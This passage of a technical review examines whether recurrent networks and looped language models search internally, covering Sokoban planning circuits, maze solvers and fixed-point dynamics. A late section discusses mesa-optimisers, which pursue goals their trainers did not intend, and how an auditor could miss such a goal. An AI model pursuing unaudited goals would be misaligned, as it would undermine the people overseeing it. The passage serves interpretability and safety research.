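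The levels that benefited tended to have longer optimal solutions. In levels that the network solved with six idle steps but not without them, the network without idle steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. This mistake is understandable given the reward scheme, in which every step costs 0.1 and every box on a target earns 1 immediately, but the 10 points for finishing come only at the end. With the idle steps, the network placed the first three boxes later and completed the level.

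Extra time did not always help. The network solved one level from another collection with up to 16 idle steps but failed with 32 or more, while another level needed 128. An adapted version of the network solved long zigzag levels, which require little cleverness, up to a size of 15 by 15, but failed on anything larger regardless of the number of idle steps.

The agent sometimes took extra time without being made to. It would walk in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carried a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training reinforces it because it gives the network more ticks before a move it can't undo. Most of the circles began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of these early ones. In a more direct test, the experimenters made the agent stand still for N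 steps just as it was about to walk a circle of N steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of the circles then disappeared. In at least 60% of levels, the agent went on to follow its original path for 30 steps or more.

These results could also be due to dithering. An agent with an unsettled plan may start one way, change course and come back, and extra ticks would prevent this even if the circles had no function. Two results count against this explanation, though neither is decisive. During circles, the plan read out by the probe improved by 0.96 points per step on a standard accuracy score, compared with 0.60 at matching times outside them. Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still, while the total number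 of steps spent in circles or standing still hardly changed. This is what we'd expect if training had favoured the delay itself. However, these versions differed in skill, with the success rate falling from 70% to 60% across them.

None of this requires the network to track whether it is stalling. A probe for whether the agent was currently moving in a circle did only modestly better than always predicting yes.

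Pacing also complicates the original test, because it gives the agent some extra ticks even in the condition that is supposed to have none. The 5% gain may therefore understate how much the network relies on repetition. This fits how the benefit of idle steps changed during training. It appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then slowly shrank on medium levels but not on hard ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had become better at judging when a medium level needed more time.

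### Small mazes in training, large mazes in testing

Mazes allow a harder version of the test, because the experimenter can enlarge the maze as well as run the network for longer. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on pictures of mazes 9 pixels square and tested them on mazes 13 pixels square. The network repeats a block of four layers and then marks the pixels on the route. With the 20 iterations used in training, it solved about half of the larger mazes. Five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

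Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same pattern on a task that involves no search. The network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which requires keeping a running total but not weighing alternatives. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved about a third of 40-bit strings with their usual number of iterations, and more than 90% of the longer test strings with more iterations. In the example they plotted, the network settled the early positions first and then moved along the string. Passing the extra-iterations test is therefore not evidence of search in particular.

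The bit-string experiments also helped rule out the explanation that extra iterations worked because information needed more time to travel. Networks without repetition did far worse on the longer strings, although they were deep enough for the same parts of the input to reach each output. Even with 528 layers, they solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings.

The scoring favours longer runs because Schwarzschild and colleagues took the network's answer from the iteration at which it was most confident, and a longer run gave them more answers to choose from. They needed a rule like this because the networks often solved a problem and then spoiled the solution if they kept running.

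Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this failure "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. Recall gives the network the original maze again at every iteration. Progressive training starts the network from a half-finished state, reached after a random number of iterations, and trains it to complete the solution from there, so that it can't learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration.

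Networks trained on the same small mazes, with at most 30 ticks, solved 97% of mazes 59 pixels square and 74 out of 100 mazes 201 pixels square. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show mazes 801 pixels square that a network solved in 20,000 ticks.

They then disturbed the networks mid-run. When they erased all the activations after a maze was solved, the network solved it again from scratch. When they replaced the activations with those from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze it was being shown. When they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, it corrected its answer within a few ticks. These results are good evidence of optimisation in Flint's broad sense, and the last one suggests that the system is also retargetable. But they fit error correction at least as well as search, since progressive training consists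 largely of practice at repairing unfinished answers.

### What the maze network had learned

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the best maze network from that work on mazes made harder in ways other than size. When the mazes differed only in size, the network solved every test maze up to 99 pixels square, given 3,000 iterations.

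But the network was trained only on mazes with exactly one route from start to end, and every start was at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on mazes of the training size dropped from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not restore it. When they added loops, so that a maze could have several routes, accuracy fell steeply, and running the network beyond 30 iterations did not change its answers.

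In mazes with loops, the network's wrong answers left the loops in the solution, as a method called dead-end filling does. That method's rule is as simple as the grid's. At each tick, it fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, unless the square is the start or the goal. In the grid with the extra wall, the corridor extends one square beyond the start and one beyond the goal. A single tick fills those two squares and leaves exactly the six-move route. In the original grid, every square of the ring has two open neighbours, so the rule fills nothing and returns the whole ring. It cannot select the four-move route over the six-move one.

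Across 143,000 mazes with varying sizes and numbers of loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including on mazes that dead-end filling gets wrong. Larger mazes have longer dead ends, which take more iterations to fill, so dead-end filling easily passes the extra-iterations test. But it never generates, scores or chooses between routes. The best-known success of the test on mazes therefore probably comes from a procedure that is not search in the strict sense.

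Even this description is only approximate. Dead-end filling works when the start has two open neighbours, as in the corridor, but the network often fails there. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system pursues an aim that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Finding the shortest route and removing the dead ends do give the same answer in every training maze. It is less clear that the second should be called a goal, since the network may simply have learned a method that doesn't cover loops.

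When Knutson and colleagues included even a few loops in the training mazes, the new networks performed much better overall but generalised less well to larger mazes. Their behaviour did not match any known algorithm.

Bansal and colleagues had inferred that their network approaches a fixed point, because its activations changed less and less. Knutson and colleagues found that it was still switching back and forth after 3,000 ticks. In 98 of 100 mazes measuring 59 by 59 pixels, it alternated between two states, and in the other two it alternated between two loops of states. The answers were still correct, but a program that waited for the activations to stop changing before accepting an answer would wait forever. Inspecting any single tick would not reveal this problem.

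### Answers found and lost again

The most recent work shows how much the result depends on the training run and on when the experimenter stops the iterations. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on the same small mazes and tested them on mazes 31 pixels square. With standard training, one run solved nearly every maze and another solved only about 48%. Progressive training, which had worked so well for Bansal and colleagues, averaged only 75%, also with a wide spread. A claim that recurrent networks extrapolate to large mazes may therefore depend on which trained network someone examined.

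DART itself replaces the single correct answer in training with a slightly blurred version of it and adds a second network that learns to tell the first network's answers from these targets. This brought accuracy on the larger mazes to 99.9%. On chess puzzles, where the network must find the best move, it was less successful at keeping an answer once it had one:

| Training method | Best accuracy at any tick | At tick 40 | At tick 50 |
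|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progressive | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DART | 84.8% | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| DART and progressive | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

The standard network performed best at tick 30. An experimenter who compared ticks 20 and 30 would probably report that more time helps the network, while one who compared ticks 30 and 40 would report that more time ruins its performance. A network could find a good move by comparing several and then lose it because it has no way to retain it, so a failure to improve with more time is only weak evidence against search.

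Tran and colleagues trained a Tiny Recursive Model, which runs one small block of layers many times, on Sudoku puzzles with 20% of the cells hidden. When half the cells were hidden, doubling the amount of repetition raised accuracy only from 32.3% to 32.6%. They conclude that such models refine their predictions but have no explicit mechanism for checking them, exploring alternatives or backtracking. The design does lack such a mechanism, but training might still produce one inside the repeated block, and accuracy scores alone would not reveal it.

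### Trying to tell search from refinement

Different ways of solving a maze can produce similar intermediate answers. In one maze that Schwarzschild and colleagues display, the network has marked two routes leading away from the same endpoint by the fourth tick, and only the correct one remains by the seventh. The network may have considered both routes and chosen one, but dead-end filling would produce much the same sequence, because a wrong branch stays open until the filling has worked its way back from the far end.

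Another approach is to test whether the network needs more time on the same problems as a known search algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues ran A*, a standard search method, on their Sokoban levels and counted the positions it examined before finding a solution. This count did not correlate with the number of idle steps the network needed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their strict sense. The result is evidence against a search that resembles A*, but it is little evidence against one guided by different rules of thumb, because the levels that are hard for A* might be easy for that search.

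## A recurrent network whose planning has been traced to its weights

Watching the Sokoban network play could not settle whether it searches. Two overlapping research groups have since looked inside networks of this design, which run three layers three times before each move. Both found something like *bidirectional search*, which extends routes forward from a starting point and backward from a goal until they meet. Bush, Chung and colleagues read plans from the activations and then edited them in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a separately trained network and traced much of its procedure to the weights in *Interpreting learned search* (2025). Their conference paper appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

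### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues define a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. The definition doesn't require a separate model of the game. To look for evidence of planning, they first probed the agent for concepts that a planner would need, then tracked how those concepts changed over time, and finally altered them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

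The experimenters chose two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. For example, if the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square down, the box push labels are "right" for the box's current square and the next one, "down" for the one after that, and "never" for squares that no box will leave. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the experimenters could assign them only after the episode ended.

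Each probe was linear and received the 32 activations of one layer at one square. With only 160 weights, it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board, and the probes trained on activations did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the baseline probes a lot but made little difference to the probes trained on activations. This suggests that the network keeps the information about each square at the matching position in its memory.

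When Bush and colleagues displayed the labels for a whole board, the arrows formed connected paths that grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one handmade level, the agent's plan after the first tick was to push a box down into a corridor, where it couldn't have gotten behind the box to push it further. Over the next ticks, a longer route that worked replaced this plan. In other levels, the agent changed which box it planned to push to which target, or adapted its plan when the experimenters added or removed walls partway through.

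Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as signs of evaluation and describe the evidence as qualitative. This evidence is the weakest part of their case, because the examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and a network that only improved a single draft plan could also replace a bad route with a better one.

### Editing the plan

The interventions are stronger evidence. A trained probe contains a list of 32 numbers for each label, and adding the list for "never" to the activations at a square makes the network more likely to treat it as a square that nobody will use. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. They added "never" along the short route and one arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for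 a box's route, and repeated the tests with random lists of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the agent's route, so some of these edits must have diverted the agent quite often. The contrast is clearest for boxes in layer 3. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the experimenters marked only the first square of the long route, and the network also filled in the rest. This is hard to explain if the labels merely record a decision that the network makes elsewhere.

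Among 50 versions of the network saved early in training, those that gained most from idle steps were also those whose plans the probes could read best. This fits the claim that the network uses these plans when it has extra time, although many abilities improve together during training.

### Path channels

A probe can show that a plan is present without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore examined the network's stored state, which has 32 maps of the board in each layer, 96 in all. Each map, called a *channel*, holds one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and tried to work out its purpose.

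Twenty channels track box movements, each in one direction. A strong value in a "box-down" channel means that a box on that square will later go down. (In some channels the strong value is negative.) Ten more do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the others, eight mark targets and sometimes boxes or the agent, eight hold the next move, and 21 are unlabeled because nobody could tell what they do.

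A route is a trail of strong values on neighbouring squares, each giving the direction to the next, so a longer route needs no extra memory. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, and the network handles this with separate channels for different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it, "down" stays in a long-term channel while the short-term "right" value blocks its transfer. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the "right" value disappears and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

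Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether these channels carry the plan by removing their memory. At each move, they replaced the stored values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed if it were seeing the previous picture for the first time. This keeps whatever the network can work out quickly and deletes what it has built up over earlier moves. On medium levels, the replacement cut the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. Applying it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

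In a second test, they edited activations to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take, in 10,000 situations. They compared their channel labels with the probes from their 2024 work:

| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
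| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

For boxes, the channels are only slightly better than the probe. The agent channels probably score low because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

To turn its plan into a move, the network first copies a box's route into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. The agent channels then add a path from the agent to the box. Finally, the next-move channels pick out the direction at the agent's square and spread it across the board, where the output layers read it.

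### How a route grows, stops and shrinks

The network updates its channels with *kernels*, which are three by three tables of weights. It applies the same kernel at every square, multiplying the values at that square and its eight neighbours by the weights and adding up the results. Information can therefore move only one square per application, except through a crude summary of the whole board that the design also provides.

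Routes begin in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the picture. In a "box-down" channel, for example, the encoder's weights put initial values on squares below a box and above a target. The network can start a route at both ends before it has any information about whether the ends can meet. In one "box-right" channel, however, the weights start routes only at the agent and the box.

*Linear extension kernels* then lengthen these segments by copying a direction from one square to the next. Some copy "right" onto the square to the right, extending a route forward from a box, while others copy it to the left, extending a route backward from a target. *Turn extension kernels* add corners by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. Since each layer has its own path channels,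 a route can grow by several squares between moves.

On their own, the linear kernels would extend a route through walls and past the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values on those squares, which cancel the unwanted extension. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism a *transition model*, meaning a representation of which positions can follow from which actions. It is narrower than a classical planner's transition model because it extends each box's route separately instead of representing whole board positions.

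The extension kernels can also remove a route. If a segment runs into a dead end, the negative contribution from the wall can outweigh the positive one and make the value there negative. The kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones, and they work in both directions, so the negative value spreads back along the segment and erases it.

In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the linear kernels are stronger, then met a wall, turned, and ran into another wall. Negative values from the second wall spread back and weakened this branch, letting the other branch at the fork grow and connect with the route from the box. When the experimenters forced the values near the dead end to be positive, the network kept the failed branch and planned a route through the wall.

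Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They suggest that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between directions. This is plausible, but they did not separate out those cases, so the evidence for backtracking is much stronger in the long-term channels.

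### Two routes for one box

Pruning dead ends is not enough for search in the strict sense. The maze networks seemed to do something similar, and they couldn't choose between two open routes. To see how this network chooses, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Counting ticks from the start of the level, the process runs as follows:

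| Tick | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" have similar values at the box's square |
| 3 to 5 | The extension kernels lengthen both routes, adding corners where needed |
| 6 | "Down" has suppressed "right" at the box's square |
| 7 to 8 | The remaining extension of the plan comes to an end |

The mechanism behind tick 6 is *winner-takes-all* inhibition. At each square, the short-term channel for each direction reinforces itself and subtracts from those for the other directions. The long-term channels are not part of this inhibition, so plans for later pushes remain.

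A simplified example with invented numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and each new value is 1.2 times its own value minus 0.4 times the other's. After one application they are at 0.42 and 0.39, still too close to show a clear choice. After five they are at 0.27 and 0.06, and after six "right" is below zero. Each application only multiplies and subtracts, but it makes the difference 1.6 times larger.

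When the experimenters set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as they would in dead-end filling. The intact network held two candidate routes at once and used identifiable weights to select one. This is much better evidence for search than a plan that improves over time, because it shows that the alternatives coexist and what happens when the selection fails.

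In this level, though, the routes are equally good, and the network selects "down" only because the channel for "down" reinforces itself slightly more than the channel for "right". The timing also suggests that the network can commit to a direction before it has finished extending the plan.

These results may explain why the 2024 comparison with A* found no correlation. A* examines arrangements of the whole board one at a time, while the network extends separate routes for several boxes at once. A level could therefore require a lot of work from A* and little from the network, or the reverse.

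### Why the shorter route usually survives

When two routes differ in length, the network usually picks the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not capture length at all, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step.

The network favors the shorter route because that route connects first. Suppose a box has routes of 7 and 13 squares, and each route grows by one square at both ends with every application. The short route connects after four applications, while the long one would need seven. As soon as a valid route connects, its values strengthen and the winner-takes-all mechanism deletes the alternative.

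To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long on the left and one 7 squares long on the right. They set the network's starting activations so that each route was already planned except for its last two squares. The network extended both to the target and then picked the longer one. When they left three squares unplanned on the left and two on the right, it picked the shorter one.

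If the network compared total lengths, it would have chosen the right-hand route both times. Its choice depends instead on which route connects first and how strong each route's values are. In the first version, both routes had the same distance left to cover, and the network chose the left one because that route reached the target through linear extension, which gave it stronger values. In an ordinary level, arrival time and strength mostly favour short, straight routes. The experiment uses one level and an artificial starting state, so it reveals the mechanism but not how often the network takes a longer route in normal play.

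Plan length may still affect a separate output that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this output counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes something like the length of its plan but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

In the grid example, the rule included the cost of a step as "1 +". This network stores no such cost, and its preference for shorter routes is also easy to miss in the kernels, because the same kernels extend long and short routes alike. The preference comes only from the timing of the loop. An inspector who concluded from the missing cost that route length doesn't affect the network's choices would be wrong about almost all of its behaviour, though this would be true in the experiment with the partly completed plan.

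### Routes that fade with distance

Timing also limits how far ahead the network can plan. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and its kernels are only just strong enough for distances on that scale. On larger boards, the values weaken as the route grows, until the plan can't extend any further. If each extension passed on 90% of the value, 35% would remain after 10 squares and about 1.5% after 40. This would explain why extra idle steps did not help with the large zigzag levels, since the values would fade before the route was complete, however long the network ran.

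Taufeeque and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the stored state by 1.2. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, instead of 15 by 15, and the level with the fork at 40 by 40, instead of 20 by 20. The main text gives the factor for the largest level as 1.4, but the appendix describing the experiment gives 1.2 and shows 1.4 failing. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while values elsewhere changed chaotically. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well, so the repair was less precise than the explanation might suggest.

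### Four more networks, and what is still missing

A procedure found in one trained network might be an accident of that training run. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore trained four more networks from different random starting points and used an automatic method to find channels that predict future moves. The method found between 28 and 38 such channels in each of the five networks. All five had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels agree only moderately with the ones people assigned in the original network, and the replication did not repeat every experiment, but it makes it unlikely that the main components are a fluke.

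They also found that the winner-takes-all pattern in the original network was complete after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, less than 1% of the total. After that, the weights grew but the pattern stayed the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as "partially reverse-engineered", and the missing parts are not minor. The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. In one table, the researchers describe these channels as not very useful, but in the main text they write that some are important at times and seem to matter more on difficult levels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and returns to the first to save steps.

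Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network chooses, and not always for the better. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Nobody has explained this either.

Even the labelled channels contain more than their labels describe. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the current board and the future moves of the agent and boxes. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the actual values, compared with 21% when they used only the current board. For agent channels, the correlations were 51% and 13%. Some of the shortfall from 100% is expected, because a channel can hold a route that the network later rejects, and the agent's actual moves would not reveal that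 route. Writing a program with only the known mechanisms and counting the levels it solves would be a good test of how much is missing.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. The worry was that such a system could pursue a goal its designers did not intend, because training selects for good behaviour without determining what the system optimises. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles the question of whether an agentic mesa-optimiser exists. Other researchers had applied the term to transformers that in effect fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agentic.

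The case that the network plans is fairly strong. Nobody programmed it to plan, and training rewarded it only for playing well, but it holds alternative routes, rejects those that fail, selects one and acts on it. It also has something like a goal, since its kernels start routes at whatever targets appear in the picture. If a target is placed elsewhere, the same weights produce a route to it.

Whether the Sokoban network counts as a mesa-optimiser depends on the definition. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a slide presentation by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines a mesa-optimiser as an AI that optimises a goal and is itself the product of an optimiser. The network fits this definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also requires a search for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective. The network clearly represents where the targets are, but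 it is less clear that it represents a score. The values along a route depend on how strongly its segments support one another and whether they have hit an obstacle. They don't measure how much reward the route would bring, and they leave out its length, which the training reward included. In the slides, the team says only that the network has "sort of a value function".

It seems reasonable to call the target positions an objective, since the network represents them explicitly and many classical planners also have only a goal state to reach, with no score. But this kind of objective differs from a learned measure of what is good, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about a trained system's values.

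Another problem is that the label can apply to very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes 2023 work that led to the Sokoban project, calls a maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points. It adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers. The term fits the Sokoban network better because that network compares routes, which dead-end filling does not do, but its goals are hardly more varied. It moves boxes to targets, and there is no evidence that it could use the same mechanism for anything else.

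The history of the claim is also a reason for some caution. Taufeeque and colleagues called the network a mesa-optimiser in a 2024 post, before anyone had traced its weights. In the same year they concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in their strict sense. The later work gives the label much better support than it had at first.

The network's goal differs slightly from its training reward. A route six squares longer lowers the reward by about 0.6 points through extra pushes, compared with the 10 points earned for finishing the level. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. They hope that if agents built on language models also search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct those agents' goals. The Sokoban network offers some support for this, but it is small and its goal is visible on the board. Its preference for short routes also shows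 how an audit could miss something, because an auditor would not have found that preference among the stored values.

### What a reader of one kernel could conclude

In its ideal form, a linear extension kernel for "box-right" has one large weight and eight close to zero. Someone who saw only this kernel, and didn't know that the network applies it repeatedly, could correctly say that it copies part of each square's value to the square on its right. If they also knew what the channel meant, they might guess that a box moving right tends to keep moving right.

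They would have no reason to conclude that the kernel builds a route to a target, because the route appears only when the kernel is applied many times in a row. They also couldn't tell that the same weight erases routes, since this depends on whether a negative value arrives from elsewhere. The weight's exact size would seem unimportant, but increasing it by 20% lets the network plan across a much larger board, and increasing it by 40% can make the plan collapse.

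The real kernels are harder to read than this one. Taufeeque and colleagues display many individual kernels that connect "box-down" channels, and most do not show the ideal pattern. The pattern becomes clear when they average the kernels. Most of the channels are also offset from the board by a square or two, so a kernel that appears to move a value sideways may actually keep it in place. The researchers had to correct for this offset before the maps made sense.

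Reading the weights was still essential to showing that the same kernels both extend and prune a route, and to finding which connections select between two directions. But Taufeeque and colleagues read the kernels together with recordings of the network at play, and already knew that the network applies them repeatedly. They also needed interventions over many ticks to check their inferences.

The network is therefore an imperfect example of search arising from a repeated transparent step. Some of its kernels are simple enough to describe exactly, but a complete tick also involves the 21 unlabelled channels, and nobody can yet say what a tick will do with an arbitrary state. The parts that are understood are enough to produce competing routes, pruning and selection when the network repeats them, though none does any of this in a single application.

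## Language models that repeat their own layers

The Sokoban network stores its plans in activations laid out roughly like the board, which helped researchers find them. Looped language models also repeat layers before each output, but they are hundreds or thousands of times larger and their activations have no such layout. They produce no text between repetitions.

### How the models are built

In most looped models, opening layers (the *prelude*) turn the text into activations e, a shared block then runs r times, and closing layers (the *coda*) turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, write one pass through the block as

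*sᵢ = F(A[sᵢ₋₁; e]).*

The brackets concatenate the previous state with e, the weights in A merge the two, and F is the shared block. Supplying e again at every pass is called *input injection* and has the same purpose as recall in the maze networks.

Chen and colleagues converted OLMo-2-1B, an existing model with 16 layers. The first seven layers became the prelude, the middle four became the shared block, and the last five became the coda. With four passes through the shared block, a token goes through 28 layers.

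Four openly available models appear in much of the research. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats four layers between two opening and two closing ones. Its state starts from random numbers, and its developers varied the number of passes during training. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary Llama model that researchers adapted to repeat its middle layers. Parcae also has opening and closing layers, and it learns how strongly to carry the old state into the next pass. All three use input injection. Ouro has neither injection nor separate opening and closing layers. It repeats its whole stack, normally up to four times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe training versions of Ouro with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens.

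### Where 128 passes lead

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran these four models on 256 maths word problems. They took the state after 128 passes as an approximate end point and measured how far each earlier state was from it. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

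In a settled model, activations differ from layer to layer but repeat with each pass through the block. If the block has four layers, the state goes through the same four values in every pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. The vast majority of tokens reached one, though a few ended in other patterns.

The attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on the tokens before it, settled too. Over eight passes, each layer's pattern was most like that same layer's pattern in other passes. Blayney and colleagues prove that the patterns must settle when the state does, because every pass uses the same weights and a small change in the state can change attention only by a limited amount. Ouro's patterns also repeated over eight passes but drifted later.

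Earlier research had found that ordinary transformers work in rough stages. Information tends to move between tokens most in early layers, activations in the middle layers are the most useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the choice of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found similar stages inside each pass of the looped models. In each pass, Ouro's attention spreads and narrows much as a Llama model's does across its whole depth, even though Ouro was trained from scratch as a looped model. Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with one pass, and retrofitted Llama repeats the middle stages of the original, but Huginn's attention profile matches no ordinary model they know of.

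Each pass is therefore a poor candidate for a transparent step, because it does much of what an ordinary language model does and the measurements describe it only coarsely. How widely a layer spreads its attention does not indicate what the layer computes from the tokens it attends to.

Repeating patterns also appear in models that aren't looped. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that repeated every four layers in a model whose layers all had separate weights. Its training had started with a shallow network and deepened it by repeatedly copying layers in the middle. They also found that, on a set of simple reasoning tasks, a four-layer model scored 16.6% when it used its layers once, while a looped version that used them six times scored 33.8%. An ordinary 24-layer model scored 34.6%. But a model can do these tasks, which include copying words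 and following a series of variable assignments, without weighing alternatives.

### The spectral-radius condition

To explain why some models settle, Blayney and colleagues use a formula from the work on Parcae:

*new state = A × old state + B × e + R.*

A determines how the old state carries over, B brings in the input, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention. (This A is different from the one in Chen and colleagues' formula.) The *spectral radius* of A, written ρ(A), is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It gives the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per pass in the long run. Without R, the state is sure to settle only if ρ(A) is below 1.

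The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. If the rule is "halve the old value and add 3", starting at 0 gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and starting at 100 gives 53, 29.5 and 17.75. Both sequences approach 6. Each halving shrinks the effect of the starting value, so the 3, which stands for the input, determines where the loop ends. If the rule instead keeps the whole old value and adds 3, the numbers grow forever.

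Without input injection, A keeps the whole old state, so ρ(A) is exactly 1. Blayney and colleagues prove that a standard way of choosing the initial weights for the injection layer makes ρ(A) fall below 1 in very wide models. Training seems to leave it there:

| Model | Measured ρ(A) | What the repeated state does |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 | Settles |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 | Stable |
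| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 | Settles |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 | Stable |

The formula does not apply to Huginn or Ouro because both rescale their state between layers, so the value for Huginn means less than the others. For the retrofitted models, the condition still leaves out R, which could make a model unstable even when ρ(A) is small.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that this number matters. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models in which they replaced A with a single number, set between 0.25 and 1. Training used about eight passes on average and never more than 16. With the number at 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse when the model ran for more passes than in training. At 0.25, the predictions and the stages within each pass stayed steady up to 128 passes.

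### What settling implies about search

A model that moves quickly towards one state and stays there may be refining a single answer, or it may have searched for one. It could compare several answers in its first ten passes and keep the best one for the next hundred. The grid of distances also reaches a fixed point, and it does so by breadth-first search. Convergence is therefore consistent with both refinement and search. Ouro's drift is too, since a state can drift without the model comparing any answers.

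Evidence for search in the strict sense would have to show that the state holds at least two candidates at once and that later passes drop all but one because of some evaluation. Ideally, an experimenter would also strengthen a losing candidate, or disable whatever suppresses it, and see the outcome change. In the Sokoban study, cutting the connections between competing directions disabled this suppression, and both routes survived.

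Chen and colleagues used the coda of their converted OLMo model to read out a prediction after each of four passes. The most likely token stayed the same throughout at 95.6% of positions. Where it changed, the final choice was already among the top five after the first pass in 99.4% of cases. Extra passes therefore mostly shift probability among tokens that already ranked highly. This can still matter a lot, since a 100-token solution would contain about four changed positions, and one wrong digit can spoil it. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 40.9% with one pass to 56.2% with four.

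These numbers are evidence for refinement, but the candidates are single tokens. A model might compare two ways of solving a problem that begin with the same word, and this readout would not detect the comparison.

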